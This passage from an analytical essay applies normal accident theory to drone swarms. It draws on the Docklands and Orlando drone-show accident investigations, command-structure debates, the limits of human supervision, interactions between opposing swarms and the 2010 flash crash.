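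Some of this uniformity is deliberate. UNIDIR notes that organisations with unusually good safety records, such as aircraft carrier crews, try to reduce variation in how people act because variation causes errors. Standard training can make ordinary mistakes rarer but leave everyone likely to miss the same things. When one operator controls a whole swarm, differences between people offer no protection, and a single mistake can reach every drone.

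### One wind limit at Docklands

Official investigations of two drone-show accidents give unusually detailed evidence about faults that many drones share. Both shows used scripted formations, not decentralised swarms, so the accidents can show the effects of shared limits and settings, but not how a fault spreads when drones respond to their neighbours.

On 14 July 2023, 500 identical quadcopters took off from a wharf in Melbourne's Docklands for a ten-minute show over Victoria Harbour, and the operator lost 427 of them. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) explains the losses in its final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft). Damoda, the manufacturer, had set a wind limit of 8 metres a second for all its drones.

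Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured a wind of 7 metres a second on the ground. The pilot knew the wind was probably stronger higher up, but went ahead. The wind passed the limit shortly after take-off, and 85 drones were reporting errors before the formation set off across the harbour. Within 40 seconds of setting off, the drones met winds of 18.5 metres a second. Up to 397 were out of position at once. Drones in the upper layers dropped into the lower ones and collided.

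The pilot ordered all the drones to hover in place. They received the order, but their motors were already at full power and could not hold them up. Just over two and a half minutes after the launch command, the ground station had lost contact with almost 400 drones, most of which fell into the harbour. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could have boiled dry in about the same time.

More drones of this model would not have helped. The operator owned 1,136 of them, all with the same wind limit.

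Neither pilot knew that the latest version of the ground software displayed the wind speed that the drones were meeting, and the software gave no alarm when the wind exceeded the limit. Both said that they would have ended the show if they had noticed the excessive wind. The copilot, who was also the company's chief pilot, had told the pilot more than once that conditions were suitable. A second pilot adds little safety if that person has the same gap in knowledge as the first and is senior enough to discourage doubt.

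### One wrong centre point in Orlando

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements launched a 500-drone holiday show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Several drones crossed paths during take-off and collided. One struck a seven-year-old boy and seriously injured him. The wind was light, and this time the shared fault was in the settings. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) summarises what the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found:

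- The centre of the show was about 5 metres from its intended position in the software, which therefore assigned drones to the wrong paths.
- The show's heading was about 7 degrees off. The misalignment brought the show about 18 metres closer to the audience.
- When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change.
- The company had reduced the buffer on its geofence, the virtual boundary around the show, from 5 metres to 1 metre 12 days earlier. The pilot had not updated the laptop, and the larger buffer reduced the safety margin.

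Sky Elements had no formal procedure for a second person to check these settings. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* adds that the crew rebooted the entire fleet in the last minutes before the show because some drones had not accepted their launch data.

Nearly all the drones had the wrong centre and heading, but only about 48 came down. The rest completed the show and landed. If every drone had flown 5 metres too far to one side, the whole pattern might have moved without a collision. The collisions happened because some of the paths now conflicted with each other.

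The interactions that led to both accidents were foreseeable. Pilots know what too much wind does to a small drone, and a second person could have found the wrong centre point before launch. On Perrow's chart, both shows resemble the dam more than the nuclear plant. Their interactions were mostly linear, but there was too little time and space to contain a failure.

Drones able to avoid one another might have collided less in both shows, but they still could not have flown in winds of more than twice their limit. Drones under decentralised control would also still share some other dependencies. At Docklands, a single ground receiver corrected the drones' satellite positions, reducing the error from several metres to centimetres. The drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart, so losing that receiver could have put all of them at risk of collision. A decentralised swarm flying equally close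 together would have the same problem if its drones all relied on one receiver.

### When spares add to the risk

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that spares can make a system less safe, even if they work as intended. UNIDIR reproduces his comparison of two schools of accident research. The more optimistic one holds that duplication can turn unreliable parts into a reliable system. The other, which follows Perrow, holds that duplication often causes accidents because it adds hidden interactions, makes the system harder to understand and encourages risk-taking.

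After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that this could reduce security in three ways. An extra guard might be an insider who disables the other defences, which Sagan calls common-mode error. Guards might also become less careful because they rely on one another, and managers who feel safer might take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a growing number of guards and found support for two of the three mechanisms, including common-mode error.

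For drones, the first mechanism could make the risk of a shared failure grow with the size of the swarm. In the earlier example, the 1% risk of a shared fault was the same however many drones flew. Suppose instead that each drone has a 1-in-10,000 chance of disabling the whole swarm, perhaps by flooding the radio channel with messages. A swarm of 100 then has a risk of about 1%, and a swarm of 200 has a risk of about 2%. The second hundred drones double this risk, while protecting only against independent failures that were already very unlikely to stop the mission. This is a reason to avoid adding large numbers of spares, but not to forgo the first ten or twenty.

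These accidents provide less evidence that spares encourage risk-taking. The operator's review of Docklands mentioned the pilot's strong confidence in the fleet, but that confidence came from more than 30 shows without an incident, not from having spare drones. The ATSB puts more weight on pressure and workload. The harbour was closed for only 15 minutes, the client and new senior managers wanted the show to go ahead, and the pilot spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the flight paths away from a boat's mast.

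UNIDIR extends the argument to automation meant to back people up. Such automation often changes the operator's job without making it easier, and autopilots have contributed to accidents even when they were working correctly. Surprises are most likely when a machine acts without an immediate order, its operator does not fully understand its behaviour, and it provides little feedback. All three conditions existed at Docklands, where the drones began crossing the harbour automatically, the crew did not know about the wind display, and the software gave no wind alarm.

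### Making drones fail differently

Mixing drones with different hardware and software reduces the risk from shared faults only if the swarm can complete its mission without all the drones of one type. Suppose the 100 drones in the example are of two types, 50 of each, and each type has an independent 1% chance of a fault that stops all its members. Because the mission needs 80 drones, losing either type ends it. The risk of a shared fault ending the mission is then about 2%, twice as high as with identical drones.

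If the commander instead sends 25 drones of each of five types, 125 in total, losing one type leaves 100. The mission then fails only if at least two types fail, which happens about 0.1% of the time, or about a tenth as often as with the original swarm. This improvement requires both the mixture and the extra drones, since adding 25 identical drones would have left the risk at 1%.

The types must also have different weaknesses. All Damoda models had the same wind limit and used the same flight control software, so adding another Damoda model at Docklands would have removed neither weakness. Drones from different manufacturers may still depend on the same navigation satellites. Mixing types can also add unplanned interactions, so a mixed fleet may have looser coupling but greater interactive complexity.

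A uniform fleet is easier to test, because one drone can reveal a limit that all of them share. The operator's wind plan at Docklands allowed the crew to send up a single drone before the show, but the pilot did not know this. The ATSB judged it highly likely that such a drone would have met the same winds and confirmed that conditions were unsuitable. The operator now makes these test flights, though it might need five of them if it flew five types of drone.

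Staged updates apply a similar idea to software. The owner installs a new version on a few drones and watches them for a while before updating the rest. A bad update can then disable only part of the fleet, if the trial includes the conditions that trigger the fault. A trial far from the date line might not have revealed the F-22s' problem, but sending one aircraft across first would have.

During a staged update, however, drones with different versions may have to fly together. If the new version changes how they calculate bids in an auction, for example, two drones could assign themselves the same target. Orlando illustrates the risk of incomplete changes, since two drones there had a different show position from the other 498. Crews can keep the versions apart until the update is complete, but this leaves fewer drones available for each mission.

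Ground equipment and pilots' knowledge need updating too. Sky Elements changed its geofence standard but not the setting on the laptop, and the Docklands pilots used new ground software without knowing about one of its most useful features. The ATSB recommended that the operator make sure all its pilots understand future software changes before they fly. It also recommended that the manufacturer add an active wind alert, which would rely less on each pilot's memory.

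Local fallback modes, such as hovering or returning to the launch point, let each drone respond to a fault without waiting for the ground station. Designers often judge such a response by its effect on one drone, but a shared fault may trigger it in hundreds. Drone boats off California idled together in this way. At Docklands, returning to the launch site was a reasonable choice for a single drone, but the ATSB warned that ordering the whole formation to return would probably have caused many collisions because the drones could not detect obstacles. In Orlando, the pilot judged it safer to let the remaining drones finish their programmed show than to stop them in mid-air.

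Designers could give drones separate landing places, heights or return times so that they don't all respond in the same way at once. The operator would then have several kinds of behaviour to follow, and the drones would need enough power to wait their turn. If 500 drones started back one a second, the last would leave more than eight minutes after the first. The Docklands drones had enough battery to wait that long in calm weather, but they could not hover in the wind that brought them down.

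## Deciding how much command to centralize

The pilot at Docklands could send one order to all 500 drones but did not know how strong the wind was where they were flying. The drones measured the wind, but their software did not call off the show. Perrow argued that a system's position on his chart determines where authority should lie.

### What each quadrant calls for

In a tightly coupled system, events move fast and in a fixed order, and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system, so Perrow concludes that they should make the decisions. In a complex system, trouble often starts when several small failures combine in an unexpected way. Usually only the people closest to the equipment can work out what is happening, so they need the freedom to investigate and act. Together, the two arguments give an answer for each quadrant of his chart.

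| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Central authority (a dam) | Central and local authority, which conflict (a nuclear plant) |
| **Loose coupling** | Either kind (a post office) | Local authority (a university) |

Engineers can prepare an emergency plan for a dam because they know how its parts affect one another, and the staff can follow the plan without debate. In a post office, clerks and managers can see what has gone wrong and have time to fix it. University departments understand their own problems best, and the university has enough slack to absorb their mistakes.

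A nuclear plant needs both central and local authority. At Three Mile Island, the operators followed the training they had been given from above and made the accident worse. Perrow reports that the rest of the core might also have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. This supports letting people on the spot question the prescribed response. But in a tightly coupled plant, one operator's experiment could upset equipment that another operator is trying to control.

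Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for a system to be centralized and decentralized at the same time, a problem known as the centralization–decentralization dilemma. He found that risky systems usually relied too much on central authority, which designers and managers tend to prefer, though he granted that immediate central responses had advantages. The only clear solution he saw was to redesign the system extensively and accept lower efficiency.

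### How command changes a system's position

Perrow's dilemma is about who should command a system, given its position on the chart. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), under normal accident theory the form of command also changes that position. Decentralizing loosens a system's coupling but makes it more complex, and centralizing does the opposite. If so, a designer cannot place a swarm on the chart before choosing its command structure.

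The auction with three drones fits this claim. When jamming silenced one drone, the others reassigned its target, so two drones flew to the same place. An operator assigning all the targets could have avoided that by not reassigning the silent drone's target, but a fault in the operator's station would have left all three drones without new orders.

The robots that searched for a beacon fit the claim less well. They had no central controller, yet one stuck robot held back the others because each steered by its neighbours. Decentralizing decisions loosens coupling only if the units also depend less on one another. Central rules can loosen coupling too, as separation rules did in air traffic control. The claim is therefore a useful warning about side effects, but it doesn't always hold.

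### Detailed command and mission command

Armies also debate how much to centralize command. Under detailed command, headquarters plans an operation in detail and subordinates follow the plan. Under mission command, the commander states the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. In *Organizational Systems Theory and Command and Control Concepts*, Shoults (2013), a US Army colonel studying at the Army War College, used Perrow's chart to choose between them. The Army had recently made mission command its doctrine and dropped the term "detailed command". Shoults thought this went too far.

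In Shoults's scheme, a raid is linear and tightly coupled, so it suits detailed command, with checklists and repeated rehearsals. Humanitarian aid is linear and loosely coupled, so the commander can choose either detailed command or mission command, depending on how experienced the subordinates are. Counterinsurgency is complex and loosely coupled, and it needs mission command because a method that works in one valley may fail in the next.

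Nuclear warfare is complex and tightly coupled. Shoults gives the example of Able Archer 83, a 1983 NATO exercise that, in his account, Soviet leaders mistook for preparations for a nuclear attack. In such cases subordinates need the authority to react quickly, while a central commander has to keep their actions from interfering with one another. According to Shoults, detailed command alone makes matters worse because it tightens the coupling.

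The paper also contains a scale of command styles, which Shoults took from a 2003 study by Christopher Wilbeck. The scale runs from "a mob or swarm with no controlling authority" except a common goal to "mindless automatons" that do only what a single headquarters directs. A drone swarm can resemble both extremes, because there may be nobody directing the individual drones in flight, yet each drone does only what its software specifies.

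According to Shoults, different levels of command can use different styles in the same operation. In a counterinsurgency, national leaders face obscure problems and high stakes, and are likely to use detailed command. Commanders below them use mission command to discover what works where. Companies and platoons have more predictable tasks and can use either style, while the smallest units use detailed command. The style can also change from one phase to the next. At Abu-Ageila in Egypt in 1967, the Israeli general Ariel Sharon controlled the assault on fortified positions in detail, then switched to mission command, as planned, once the defences began to give way.

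Most of these cases are illustrations, and Shoults accepts that people could argue indefinitely about where an operation belongs. Abu-Ageila was a real battle, but it is only one success. The proposal answers Perrow when different decisions or phases need different kinds of authority, but not when one decision needs both kinds at once, as the decision to cut back the cooling did at Three Mile Island.

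### Mission command for a swarm

In *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, Hälterlein (2025) studied American military documents, think-tank reports and robotics papers, and found that thinking about swarms was moving towards mission command, in which a person gives the swarm instructions for the whole mission and the drones make the lower-level decisions. For example, the person might set the goal, area, time limit and permitted targets, while the drones choose their own routes and spacing and divide up the tasks.

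*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, November 2026), a literature review, recommends a similar division for disaster response. Drones may search, map and detect hazards by themselves, while people decide whom to rescue first, how much risk responders should take, and what to do in exceptional cases. Longo argues that human control requires people to control the mission's purpose and boundaries, and to be able to understand, challenge and answer for what the system does, but does not require anyone to direct every movement.

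This arrangement deals with part of Perrow's dilemma. A person makes the decisions that need an overall view or moral judgement, and can often make them before launch. The drones, which have the latest local data, make the decisions needed within a second. The area and time limits also restrict how far an error can spread, provided the drones obey them.

A drone that decides locally is not a local operator in Perrow's sense. An operator can notice that a situation makes no sense, try something that is not in the manual, or refuse an order. A drone normally applies rules that designers wrote centrally, perhaps years earlier, for situations they had in mind. The GARC drone boat's keep-away rule, for example, made no allowance for a tow rope. Applying such rules locally gives the swarm the speed and uniformity that tight coupling requires. It also gives the swarm quick access to local information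 during unexpected interactions, but no one on the spot understands that information. Under mission command, designers therefore face much of the dilemma that would otherwise arise on the battlefield.

How much control shifts from commanders to designers depends on what a commander can change for each mission. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, compares two American air defence systems. Commanders of the Aegis naval system write a specific set of rules for each deployment, and someone has to insert a physical key before it can fire. Patriot operators choose from modes that others have programmed. On one view, Aegis reflects the commander's intent, while Patriot reflects that of its designers and testers. Verbruggen expects swarm operators to rely mainly on "playbooks" of ready-made tactics, which puts them closer to the Patriot operators.

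Giving commanders more settings would let them fit the rules more closely to the mission, but it would also give them more to get wrong, as happened with the centre point in Orlando.

Software that interprets orders in ordinary language could narrow the gap between a drone and a local operator. A drone could request new orders if it detected that its current ones no longer suited what its camera showed. But drones running the same model might all misread the same situation.

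Hälterlein is more pessimistic about both halves of the arrangement, arguing that neither advance programming nor a person with the power to abort can rule out unintended attacks, because small local changes can have large and uncertain effects on a swarm. That is true, but some swarms are less uncertain than others. The tests near Bordeaux showed that designers can measure which settings make a flock sensitive. A commander could avoid those settings in an armed swarm, or confine it to an area small enough that an odd manoeuvre would do little harm.

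### How many drones one person can supervise

Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, survey ways of measuring an operator's work. Two of these measures give a rough limit on how many drones one person can look after individually. Interaction time is how long one drone needs the operator's attention. Neglect time is how long it can then go without attention before its errors become unacceptable. If the operator attends to the drones in turn,

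largest number of drones = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

Suppose each drone needs 10 seconds of an operator's attention and can then go 90 seconds without it. The operator can attend to nine others in that time, so the limit is ten drones per operator. With 100 drones, each round would take 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. The limit also falls in worse conditions. If gusts cut the 90 seconds to 20, the same operator can look after only three drones.

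Swarm designers try to get around this limit by letting the operator command groups. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, tested this during exercises for OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. A single trained commander directed a mixed swarm in mock towns at several military training sites. The swarm grew with each multi-day exercise until it had more than 100 vehicles. According to Oregon State University, the commander chose a "play", like a quarterback in American football, and could make small adjustments to it.

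The commanders rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the last exercise they also wore sensors, and an algorithm estimated their overall workload from five components. The estimates often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, according to Adams in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. The commanders still completed their missions, often in difficult heat and wind.

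ZME Science reports that commanders were often overloaded when they had to devise new tactics or reconsider who should do which task. The number of vehicles was not the main cause. A situation that no play fits may therefore add far more to a commander's workload than extra vehicles in a play that is working.

These results are good evidence that one trained person can complete missions with 100 robots, but they are less reassuring about accidents. Somebody most needs to understand a complex system when the plan stops working, which is also when the commander has the least attention to spare. A few minutes is long enough for serious harm, as it was at Docklands.

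### When intervening makes matters worse

To choose the right order, an operator needs to know what the swarm is doing and how it will respond. Verbruggen's review of the technical literature found that operators often struggle with both. They tend to judge a swarm by its visible features, such as its shape, which may not show how well it is performing. If the drones reach decisions by voting, the operator may be unable to see how close they are to agreement. Limited bandwidth adds delay, so the operator's display may be out of date.

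Delayed feedback can cause an operator to overcorrect. Suppose a flock is heading 20 degrees too far left. The operator orders a turn of 20 degrees to the right, which takes the flock 15 seconds to complete. Five seconds after giving the order, the operator sees no change on the screen, because the picture is several seconds old, and repeats the order. The flock will end up heading 20 degrees too far right, even though it carried out both orders correctly.

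Neglect benevolence is the idea that waiting can be better than acting. In Verbruggen's example, a swarm has begun to break up, and repeated orders to rejoin may fragment it further, whereas leaving it alone might let it recover. The orders could cause further fragmentation if, for example, each drone turned towards the centre of its own group. Verbruggen calls this hands-off way of operating highly counterintuitive and doubts that swarms suit tasks that need constant control or urgent decisions, which would include many military tasks.

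Neglect benevolence is a reason to give a slowly turning swarm time, but a swarm heading towards a crowd needs an immediate order. The operator has to tell these cases apart, so a display showing whether the swarm is still responding to the last order would be more useful than a larger map of the drones' positions.

Hälterlein describes the same problem as a choice between governing too much and too little. Too little control leaves harmful collective behaviour unchecked, while too much can destroy the swarm's ability to adapt or even cause the behaviour the operator wanted to prevent. Some military writers conclude that commanders should keep their forces near the "edge of chaos", where they adapt best. This is doubtful as a general rule for drones, because in the Bordeaux simulations an intruder brought drones very close to one another when the swarm was near the transition.

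Even strong supporters of swarming have wanted someone to keep an overall view. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt promoted swarming as a military doctrine in a 2000 study for the RAND Corporation. Hälterlein notes that they thought animal swarms lacked this overall view, or "topsight", and that a military swarm would need it.

A supervisor can also have too little to do. Hussein and colleagues warn that a swarm that works well from the start can make its operator complacent and less likely to notice a later failure. They describe systems that adjust how much the swarm does by itself. The operator can trigger the adjustment, but an overloaded operator may do so too late. The software can trigger it instead, or the operator and software can share control over the timing.

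Researchers are developing software that makes this adjustment by estimating the operator's mental load from brain activity, heart rate and eye movements. Longo points out that operators may not understand why the swarm has suddenly taken over a task. Operators who rarely make difficult decisions may also lose the skill to make them. Software that relieves operators on ordinary days could therefore leave them less prepared for an emergency.

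The operator may still be blamed for failures that designers and managers helped to cause. Longo uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest the system, who absorbs this blame. Longo says real oversight requires, among other things, the power to change the outcome and access to the relevant information. A commander with an abort button but a misleading screen lacks that information.

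### The reply from high reliability theory

Some organizations seem to have combined centralization with decentralization, which Perrow thought might be impossible. High reliability theory grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley, on aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous operations with few serious accidents. According to Williams and Yampolskiy's summary of the theory, these organizations centralize their goals and safety culture but decentralize their decisions. Because everyone has absorbed the same priorities, a person acting alone is likely to serve the organization's goals.

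Authority can also shift with the situation. Orders come down the hierarchy in routine work, but in an emergency the person who best understands the problem takes charge, regardless of rank, and then the hierarchy resumes. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that this evidence does not refute Perrow. A sailor may stop a landing but not order one, and the conditions for stopping it are fairly simple. The researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when crews had plenty of slack to delay flights or divert aircraft. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct most mistakes. Local initiative works in such systems because they are loosely coupled.

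Dulac and colleagues warn that uncoordinated individual action can cause an accident in a tightly coupled and complex system. They cite the Zeebrugge ferry accident, in which the people responsible for the ship's design, cargo and timetable, among others, each made decisions without knowing how these would combine with everyone else's. This is a strong objection, but it does not rule out high reliability methods in systems that have some slack or can acquire it.

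Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", in which people gradually depart from written procedures during long periods of success because their own methods are more efficient. This does little harm while each group works separately, but if an emergency forces the groups to coordinate closely, they may find that they no longer follow the same rules. The term comes from Scott Snook's study of a 1994 accident in which two American fighters shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq. Perrow says that many small mistakes and organizational mismatches contributed to that accident, the one failure in more than 1,000 sorties.

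The people around a drone can drift in this way, though its software does not. Crews may skip a second check after 30 uneventful flights, or keep using an old setting after the standard has changed.

### What a swarm could borrow

A swarm's closest equivalent to a shared culture is a set of limits stored in every drone, such as the permitted area and targets. These limits make the drones consistent, but a drone that stores only a rule cannot recognise a case that its writers overlooked, the way a sailor who knows why the rule exists can.

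The sailor's veto is easier to copy. Designers could let any drone stop an attack but never start one. But if one drone could cancel the whole mission, false alarms would become a problem. Suppose each of 100 drones has an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm during a mission. There would be at least one false alarm in 63% of missions (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Requiring three drones to agree cuts this to about 8%, but then the swarm will ignore a real danger that only one drone can detect.

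A false alarm on a carrier prevents one landing, and the pilot can usually try again. A swarm could limit the effect of a false alarm in the same way by letting a drone cancel its own attack, or a neighbour's, without stopping the others. The drone can usually hold fire safely, but stopping on the spot may be unsafe, as the idle boats off California showed.

Moving authority back and forth is harder. A swarm might search under local rules and return control to a person before any attack, much as Sharon changed his style of command between phases. But if the order to switch reaches only half the drones, the two halves will operate under different forms of command. To reduce this risk, each drone's permission to attack could expire after, say, five minutes unless the operator renewed it, so a drone that missed the message would go back to searching. But the operator would have to renew permissions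 on time, and jamming could end an attack that the commander still wanted.

None of these measures provides a person who can make sense of an unfamiliar problem. The most direct way to provide one is to divide the swarm among several supervisors, each with a group small enough to understand and the authority to stop it, and have a commander coordinate the supervisors. With ten supervisors for 100 drones, somebody would be more likely to notice one group behaving strangely while the commander was busy elsewhere. But the supervisors might make conflicting decisions, and the owner would lose much of the staff savings that make swarms attractive.

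Designers can also reduce the need for one kind of authority. At Camp Roberts, a central plan made before take-off assigned the aircraft separate altitudes, which left more time to correct local mistakes in flight. The plan also restricted movement, because each aircraft had to stay in its own layer.

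## Assessing two opposing swarms as one system

Two opposing swarms form a single system for as long as they are in contact, because each reacts to the other. A disturbance can start in one swarm, pass through the other and return, so the enemy can no longer be treated as a source of disturbance outside the system, as it has been up to now. Nobody designed or commands this combined system. The planners at Camp Roberts could give each of their own aircraft a separate layer of sky, but nobody can do that for an enemy's aircraft.

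Each swarm may have passed all its owner's tests, but those tests used stand-ins for the opposing swarm, because a rival will not lend its swarm or publish its software. When two friendly teams flew their swarms over the same training site in the sixth field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, they shared their vehicles' position reports. Even so, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), it was difficult to tell from the log files which team's vehicles were which. Rivals share nothing, so the interactions between their swarms are hidden in Perrow's sense, even if each side understands its own drones perfectly.

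### Two flocks that collide

In *Critical transition for colliding swarms*, Hindes, Edwards and colleagues (2021) simulated a simplified encounter between two swarms, without weapons. They sent two flocks of 50 agents towards each other. Both flocks followed the same rules of attraction and repulsion, and each held together well on its own. After they met, they usually scattered in new directions or captured each other and circled around a common centre. Occasionally they merged and flew on together.

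The outcome depended on how strongly the agents responded to one another and how far off-centre the flocks met. In a head-on collision, the flocks captured each other only at a response strength of about 0.19 or more in the model's units. The threshold fell to 0.13 at the most favourable offset and rose to 0.35 at a very wide one. Two flocks with a strength of 0.15 would therefore scatter after a head-on collision but could end up circling if they met at a slightly different offset. Hindes and colleagues derived an approximation for the lowest strength that allows capture, but considered the full map of outcomes very hard to predict without many simulations.

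The motion can also be unpredictable after capture. Kamimoto, Hindes and Schwartz (2023), in *The Chaotic Milling Behaviors of Interacting Swarms After Collision*, varied how strongly the agents repelled one another at close range. With a repulsion of 0.51, four basic patterns of movement were enough to describe 95% of the variation in the combined swarm, but with 0.89 it took about 140. From about 0.84 the motion was chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start grow until long-range forecasts fail.

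These models simplify a great deal, including by moving the agents in two dimensions and giving both flocks the same rules. Real opponents would have different rules, which should make the encounter harder to predict, but they could also end it by shooting each other down or flying home. Still, the models show that knowing how each flock behaves alone is not enough to predict what the two will do together.

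### A feedback loop between two sides

Two swarms can escalate together even if each responds moderately to the other. Suppose that, on average, Blue answers Red with 1.2 times as many drones as Red sent, and Red answers Blue with 0.9 times as many as Blue sent. If Blue begins by sending 10 drones, Red sends 9, Blue answers with 10.8, Red with 9.7, and Blue with 11.7. Each full exchange multiplies the number of drones sent by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so the number doubles in about nine exchanges and grows about a hundredfold in 60 (1.08⁶⁰ ≈ 101).

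Red always sends fewer drones than it faces, so its owner could reasonably think its rule is calming. Blue's owner could also have tested Blue against some opponents without seeing any trouble.

| Opponent's response to Blue | Effect of each exchange | Activity after 60 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| None | Activity stops | None |
| 0.8 times | × 0.96 | 0.09 times the start |
| 0.9 times | × 1.08 | 101 times the start |
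| 1.0 times | × 1.2 | About 56,000 times the start |

The loop grows whenever the two swarms' response numbers multiply to more than 1. For Blue, this happens against any opponent whose number is above about 0.83. Blue would therefore look safe in tests against an opponent set at 0.8, but the loop would grow against Red at 0.9. Blue's operators have no reliable way to learn Red's number before the swarms meet.

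A cap is one of several ways to break the loop. If Blue never sends more than 50 drones, it reaches that limit after about 21 exchanges, and Red settles at 45. The activity stops growing but does not subside. Blue can impose the cap without knowing Red's rule or getting Red's agreement.

A delay, by contrast, slows the exchanges. If each takes five seconds, 60 of them take five minutes, or 65 minutes if Blue waits a minute before each response. Each exchange still multiplies the activity by 1.08, so the delay helps only if someone uses the time to change the response or if some of the activity dies down by itself. If a tenth of it dies down during each wait, the factor falls to 1.08 × 0.9 = 0.97, and the activity shrinks with each exchange.

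The supply of drones may run out first. If Blue owns 500 drones and loses every one it sends, it cannot complete its 21st move. Completing all 60 exchanges would use up more than 12,500 of Blue's drones. Hundredfold growth is therefore much easier to imagine for actions that use up no drones, such as evasive turns or bursts of jamming, than for attacks.

Real forces do not respond in fixed proportions, so these figures are not a forecast. The example shows that neither side can tell from its own rule alone whether the pair is stable.

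### The 2010 flash crash

Scharre argues that competition adds risks that Perrow's nuclear plants do not face. Everyone who works at a plant wants it to run safely, but a military system faces opponents who want it to fail. Each side lacks information about the other and feels pressure to act faster, and their systems may interact in ways that neither expected. Either side may also deliberately attack the other's system by hacking it, feeding it false data, or exploiting its predictable reactions, a tactic Scharre calls behavioural hacking.

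The main example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly a tenth of its value in a matter of minutes. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the account that two federal regulators gave of it:

1. A mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the future value of the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion.
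2. Its program aimed to make up 9% of the trading in the previous minute, regardless of the price.
3. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, and other buyers at first absorbed the sales. Trading volume rose, and the program responded by sending in more sell orders, as CNNMoney (2010) reported.
4. In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts. Standing offers to buy fell to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.
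5. An automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When it resumed, their price stabilised, and 23 minutes later it was almost back to where it had been.

Individual shares took longer to recover. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier. The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* reports that the same company had made a sale of similar size within the previous year. That time, it did some of the trading by hand and used a program that took account of price and time, and it took five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

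Researchers still dispute the cause. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. All the short-term intermediaries together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000, so the market may have run out of capacity without any trading program behaving abnormally. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* offers suggestive evidence for another cause, a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in line between markets. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares that first fell out of line were also the first to crash.

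Accounts of the crash disagree even on how the big seller behaved. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller's program never sent orders that would execute immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders would. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market. A senior regulator called the trader's conduct "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance that contributed to the crash.

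The crash is good evidence that programs with separate owners can make a disturbance worse before people can react. It is weaker evidence for a runaway loop between rival algorithms, because such a loop is only one of the competing explanations.

### How far the analogy applies to drones

Physical limits make the coupling between two swarms looser than that between trading programs, at least until the swarms come within range of each other. Two swarms five kilometres apart, each approaching at 18 metres a second, need more than two minutes to meet, which is long enough for thousands of electronic trades. Drones also run out of power, and a drone that has been shot down cannot take part in another exchange. Jamming and the responses to it travel at the speed of radio, so that part of an encounter could resemble the stock market more closely.

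Markets are easier to halt than opposing swarms because an exchange can stop all its traders at once. On one day in August 2015, rapid price falls tripped more than 1,000 circuit breakers. In war, as Scharre puts it, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". Each side can build a pause into its own swarm, as with the cap in the example, but it may lose drones if the other side keeps attacking. Commanders therefore have a reason to remove the delay that would make the pair of swarms safer. Damage is also harder to undo in war because an engagement can kill people, whereas the index contracts recovered within half an hour.

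The analogy is therefore more useful for explaining how an unplanned exchange might begin than how large it would become. An armed swarm would probably be used up long before 60 exchanges, but a few exchanges could kill people.

### Swarms against swarms

DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017) describes a live three-day tournament between the US Army, Navy and Air Force academies at Camp Roberts that April. Teams played a form of capture the flag in a 500-metre cube of airspace. They scored by "shooting" opposing drones with simulated weapons, landing on the other side's flag, and launching many aircraft quickly and keeping them in the air. Before the event, no team had flown more than four aircraft at once. In the final, 25 aircraft fought 25 others while ten more circled in reserve. The lead changed four times before the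 Navy beat the Air Force by 86 points to 81.

When 60 aircraft were flying, the network that DARPA had built for the event reached its limits, and both teams found it harder to send commands and change tactics. Each team's launches probably made the other's swarm harder to control, although neither team attacked the other's radio links. DARPA reports no runaway exchange, but the rules would have contained one because each team had 40 aircraft, could field 25, and had to stop after 30 minutes.

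*Rule-Based Conflict-Free Decision Framework in Swarm Confrontation* (2025) describes a smaller trial in which two cooperating ground robots faced one opponent. The lone robot twice wavered between tracking and escaping because its rules conflicted under pressure from two sides, and one of the pair eventually eliminated it. One match between three robots cannot show how often this would happen in a larger fight. The intruder flights near Bordeaux are less relevant here, because only the flock had anything to defend and the intruder simply headed for the flock's centre.

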